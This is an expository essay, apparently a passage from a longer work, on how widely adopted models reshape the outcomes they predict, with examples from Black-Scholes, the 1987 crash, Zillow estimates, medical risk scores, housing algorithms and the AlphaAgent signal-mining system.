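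Suppose a share costs $100 and will be worth either $110 or $90 in a month, and borrowing is free. An option to buy it for $100 at that point will pay either $10 or nothing. A trader can get the same result by buying half a share for $50, using $45 of borrowed money and $5 of their own. The half share will be worth $55 or $45, which leaves $10 or nothing after the trader repays the loan. The option should therefore also cost $5. If it sells for $6, a trader can sell it, use $5 of the proceeds to buy half a share in the same way, and keep $1 whatever happens.

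Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's 1973 formula extends this reasoning to share prices that change continuously. *An Equation and Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) describes how the formula came to fit the market. Black and Scholes found only a rough match with option prices in New York, and the match was at first even worse at the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which opened in 1973. By the second half of the 1970s, the differences between the formula's prices and Chicago's were too small to matter economically.

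Meanwhile, Black had been selling traders sheets of theoretical prices. The traders compared options on the same stock, sold the relatively expensive ones and bought the relatively cheap ones. This pushed prices towards the formula's values.

The formula also helped make its own assumptions more realistic. It assumes that traders can buy shares entirely with borrowed money, which US rules prohibited in 1973. An exemption later let options dealers do so for hedging, as long as their shareholdings stayed close to the amount calculated from the theory.

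MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, calls this effect *Barnesian performativity*, after the sociologist Barry Barnes. It occurs when people's use of a model makes the world more like the model. MacKenzie argues that using most formulas could not have had this effect. If traders in the example had adopted a formula that valued the option at $10, anyone could have sold options for $10, reproduced the payoff for $5 and kept the difference.

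As the formula became more accurate, traders had fewer mispriced options to find with it. A model's predictions can therefore improve while its users earn less from them. Traders could still use the formula to set prices and control risk.

The formula may have caused only part of the better fit. Trading costs were falling for other reasons, which also made the formula's assumptions more realistic. Mixon (2009), in *Option Markets Implied Volatility*, argues that the model refined what option traders were already doing, and that the new exchanges were a direct cause of the growth in trading. MacKenzie accepts that comparing prices before and after adoption cannot prove what caused the change.

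### The breakdown after 1987

The fit got worse after the stock market crash of October 19, 1987. Futures on the S&P 500, contracts that track an index of large US companies, fell 29% that day. The formula assumes that share prices move randomly without sudden jumps. On that assumption, the chance of a fall that large was about 1 in 10¹⁶⁰.

Use of the formula may have contributed to the crash. Some large investors had bought *portfolio insurance*, a strategy that used Black-Scholes to limit their losses by selling more index futures as the market fell. Prices hardly change if one fund sells $5 million of futures after a small fall, but if a thousand funds do so, they sell $5 billion, the market falls further, and the strategy requires all of them to sell more. A column reposted by Today in the Markets describes portfolio insurance as sensible with a few users and dangerous on a large scale.

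MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, use the crash as their main example of a model whose use undermines its own assumptions. Traders who bought and sold options according to the formula had reduced its pricing errors. But investors who used it to decide when to sell shares made large price falls more likely, which could make the formula less accurate.

After the crash, options that protect against large falls cost more than the formula implied, a pattern called the *volatility skew*. This does not prove that portfolio insurance broke the formula, because traders could also have started charging more for protection after a crash with any other cause.

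### When accuracy is misleading

A model can also seem more accurate than it is because people trust it. The property website Zillow publishes estimates of home values. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, found that raising the estimate by $10,000 raised the expected sale price by about $1,500. Suppose buyers would pay $300,000 for a home without seeing an estimate, and Zillow puts it at $320,000. The home will sell for about $303,000, so the estimate will seem to be off by only about $17,000 when it was actually $20,000 too high.

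In Malik and Manzoor's theoretical model, smaller recorded errors make people trust the estimates more, which reduces the recorded errors further. In the extreme case, every home sells for exactly its estimate, and prices have no connection with what people would otherwise have paid. The 15% effect is evidence for the first step, but it is much weaker than complete trust would produce. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* also found that Zillow's estimates and sale prices affect each other, but in its simulations the resulting disturbances soon faded.

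In medicine, a model's accuracy can rise because it harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. It treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but radiotherapy works better on fast-growing ones.

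Suppose that when the hospital treats everyone, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive six months. Without treatment, only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive that long. The new policy stops treating this group, whom treatment could help most, so the survival rates become 60% and 20%. The model then looks more accurate because withholding treatment has widened the gap between the two groups.

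A fall in a model's accuracy after release is not always a sign of decay. If a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors prevent many of the attacks, its predictions will look wrong.

### Losses to users and gains to others

Copying can make a policy less valuable to its users and more valuable to everyone else. If a company's shares are worth $10 but trade at $9, it raises $9 million by issuing a million new shares. If traders have already corrected the price, the company raises $10 million and can afford a larger factory, but the next trader to spot the old mispricing earns nothing.

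Raymond found a similar benefit for people selling their homes. Before counties digitised their records, minority-owned homes sold for 5.8% less than similar White-owned homes in the same small neighbourhood, and afterwards they sold for 3.2% less. Investors using algorithms bought only about 4% of the minority-owned homes sold, too few for their own purchases to explain the change. The gap also shrank from 5.5% to 3.3% among people buying a home to live in, and from 8.9% to 1.9% among investors who did not use algorithms.

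Competition seems to be the main reason, because the gap shrank mostly for homes whose own records were digital, and much less for other homes nearby. But part of the sellers' gain came at buyers' expense. Average prices rose 3%, making homes less affordable even for people who had never used an algorithm.

Society does not always gain when users lose. For example, AI-written cover letters hurt employers as well as applicants. Even accurate prices can have a downside if copying becomes so cheap that nobody can earn back what they spend on finding new information.

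### What the remedies could recover

The earlier trading model gives a rough comparison of the remedies for fifteen copies. The comparison starts with each copy trading $60 million, the amount that looked best in the backtest.

| Remedy | Each copy trades ($ million) | Edge (basis points) | Monthly profit per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | −30 | −$360,000 |
| Copies retrain gradually or at different times | 24 | 24 | $28,800 |
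| Each copy counts its own impact | 23.1 | 25.4 | $32,000 |
| The provider allows only ten copies | 30 | 30 | $45,000 for ten users |
| The provider limits each copy's size | 15 | 37.5 | $45,000 |
| The copies' trades overlap by only half | 33.3 | 33.3 | $55,600 |

As before, profit counts risk as a cost. In every row except the first and the one with a size limit, the copies choose the size that suits them at the resulting price. The last row also assumes that users can find different but equally good strategies, which may be the hardest part.

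**Staggering updates** prevents violent swings but recovers little of the original edge, though the evidence for this is theoretical. A company that releases an update to randomly chosen regions first can also compare results at different levels of use. Raymond could measure the effect of algorithms on house prices partly because counties digitised their records at different times.

**Training a policy to account for its user's own impact** helps a single user very little, because other users cause most of the degradation. It is more useful to a provider that trains one model for everyone. Google's experiment with spreading drivers across similar roads is the best field evidence for this.

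A provider also has to account for how its older models have affected its training data. Scotland's health service gives family doctors a score for each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission. Suppose one group has a 30% risk, and doctors who see that score provide extra care that lowers the risk to 15%. A new model trained on the results will give the group a score of 15%. If the new model replaces the old one, doctors may stop the extra care and the risk will go back up to 30%.

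*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* suggests showing doctors the higher of the old and new models' scores. This was slightly less accurate in tests, but it might protect patients whose risk is low only because of the old model. The paper did not measure whether patients did better.

**Limiting total use** has some experimental support from the Danish job-search advice, which helped only where few people had it. But limiting the number of users means deciding whom to leave out. In the trading model, limiting each copy to $15 million gives all fifteen users the same profit that ten would earn if the provider excluded the other five. Job advice is harder to limit this way because a person either knows about a vacancy or does not.

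Providers may also lose money by limiting use. Malik and Manzoor found that every correction they considered for Zillow meant showing its estimates less widely, which could reduce its advertising income. A limit fails if rivals sell models that act the same way.

**Testing at several adoption levels** can help a provider determine whether the other remedies are necessary, though it does not itself reduce decay. In the trading model, a firm that measured an edge of 54.5 basis points with one copy and 40 with five could correctly predict 30 with ten. The Danish experiment is good evidence that such tests can find losses that an ordinary trial would miss. The tests work less well when there is a threshold, as in the forced-selling example, where five funds seemed fairly safe and seven did not. They are also slow. Farina and Perdomo point out that a large social media company might be able to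 release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

### Looking for uncommon strategies

Some investors respond to copying by buying different assets. After counties digitised their records, investors who relied on human judgement bought more of the homes that algorithms found hard to value. Raymond found that prices of these homes then rose by 4%, even though algorithmic investors bought relatively few of them. Switching to an uncommon strategy may therefore help only until enough others do the same.

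AlphaAgent (Tang, 2025) is designed to find uncommon strategies automatically. It uses the language model GPT-3.5 to propose ideas about the market, turn them into formulas that predict stock returns, and test the formulas. It represents each formula as a tree of operations and gives it a penalty that grows with the size of the largest branch it shares with any formula in a library of known signals. For example, a new formula that includes "today's trading volume divided by its 20-day average" gets a higher penalty if a known signal includes the same expression. AlphaAgent also penalises complicated formulas and checks whether each formula matches the idea behind it.

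Tang tested the system on data from 2021 to 2024. It beat an index of 500 Chinese companies by 11.0% a year after fees, compared with 5.0% for the next best method. Against the S&P 500, the figures were 8.7% and 2.8%. The US test included a fee of only 0.05% on each sale and none on purchases, so real profits could have been much lower.

On the Chinese stocks, the correlation between AlphaAgent's predictions and later returns stayed around 0.02 in each of five years. For three older sets of signals, it started between 0.022 and 0.036 and fell to almost zero. Tang attributes much of the decline in two of these sets to crowding, but has no data on who traded the signals or how much money followed them. Luck in the original data or a change in the Chinese market could also explain the decline.

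The test is also weak evidence that the penalty on familiar formulas works. AlphaAgent found very profitable signals 29% of the time with its constraints on the formulas and 16% of the time without them. But Tang removed the constraints all at once, so the improvement may have come from simpler formulas or better explanations instead.

Two formulas can also look different and still pick the same stocks. One might divide today's price by the price a month ago, while another adds up the daily returns over the same month. Their trees of operations have little in common, but they rank stocks almost identically. A penalty on common trades, like the one Benhamou and colleagues tested, addresses this more directly.

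Nobody has tested what would happen if many funds used AlphaAgent. If a thousand funds gave it the same library of signals to avoid, they might all find the same new signals. Researchers could check this cheaply by running the system a thousand times and measuring how much the resulting trades overlap.

### What a test before release can reveal

A developer can test the third condition before release by giving many copies the same cases and counting how often they make the same choice. The developer can usually tell from how people will use the model whether they compete for something scarce. The developer controls how often the model updates, but cannot be sure how quickly other people will react to it.

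The strength of that reaction is the hardest part to measure in advance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model can be highly accurate on past data even if acting on its predictions helps no one. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* explains that a medical model learns from patients whose doctors did not have its predictions. Once doctors act on those predictions, patients' outcomes change.

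Testing on several years of data does not solve this. A fixed version of Scotland's new hospital-admission score was about as accurate in 2017 as in 2015, but doctors were not using it in those years. The test could therefore detect changes in the population, but not the effects of doctors responding to the score.

A simulation can run a million copies of a policy together, but its designers have to decide how strongly prices, employers or drivers will react. In the trading model, ten copies leave an edge of 30 basis points if each $1 million of trading lowers it by 0.1 basis points, and 20 basis points if the effect is twice as strong. The developer cannot determine from past prices which figure is right, as Schmitt proved for a simple case.
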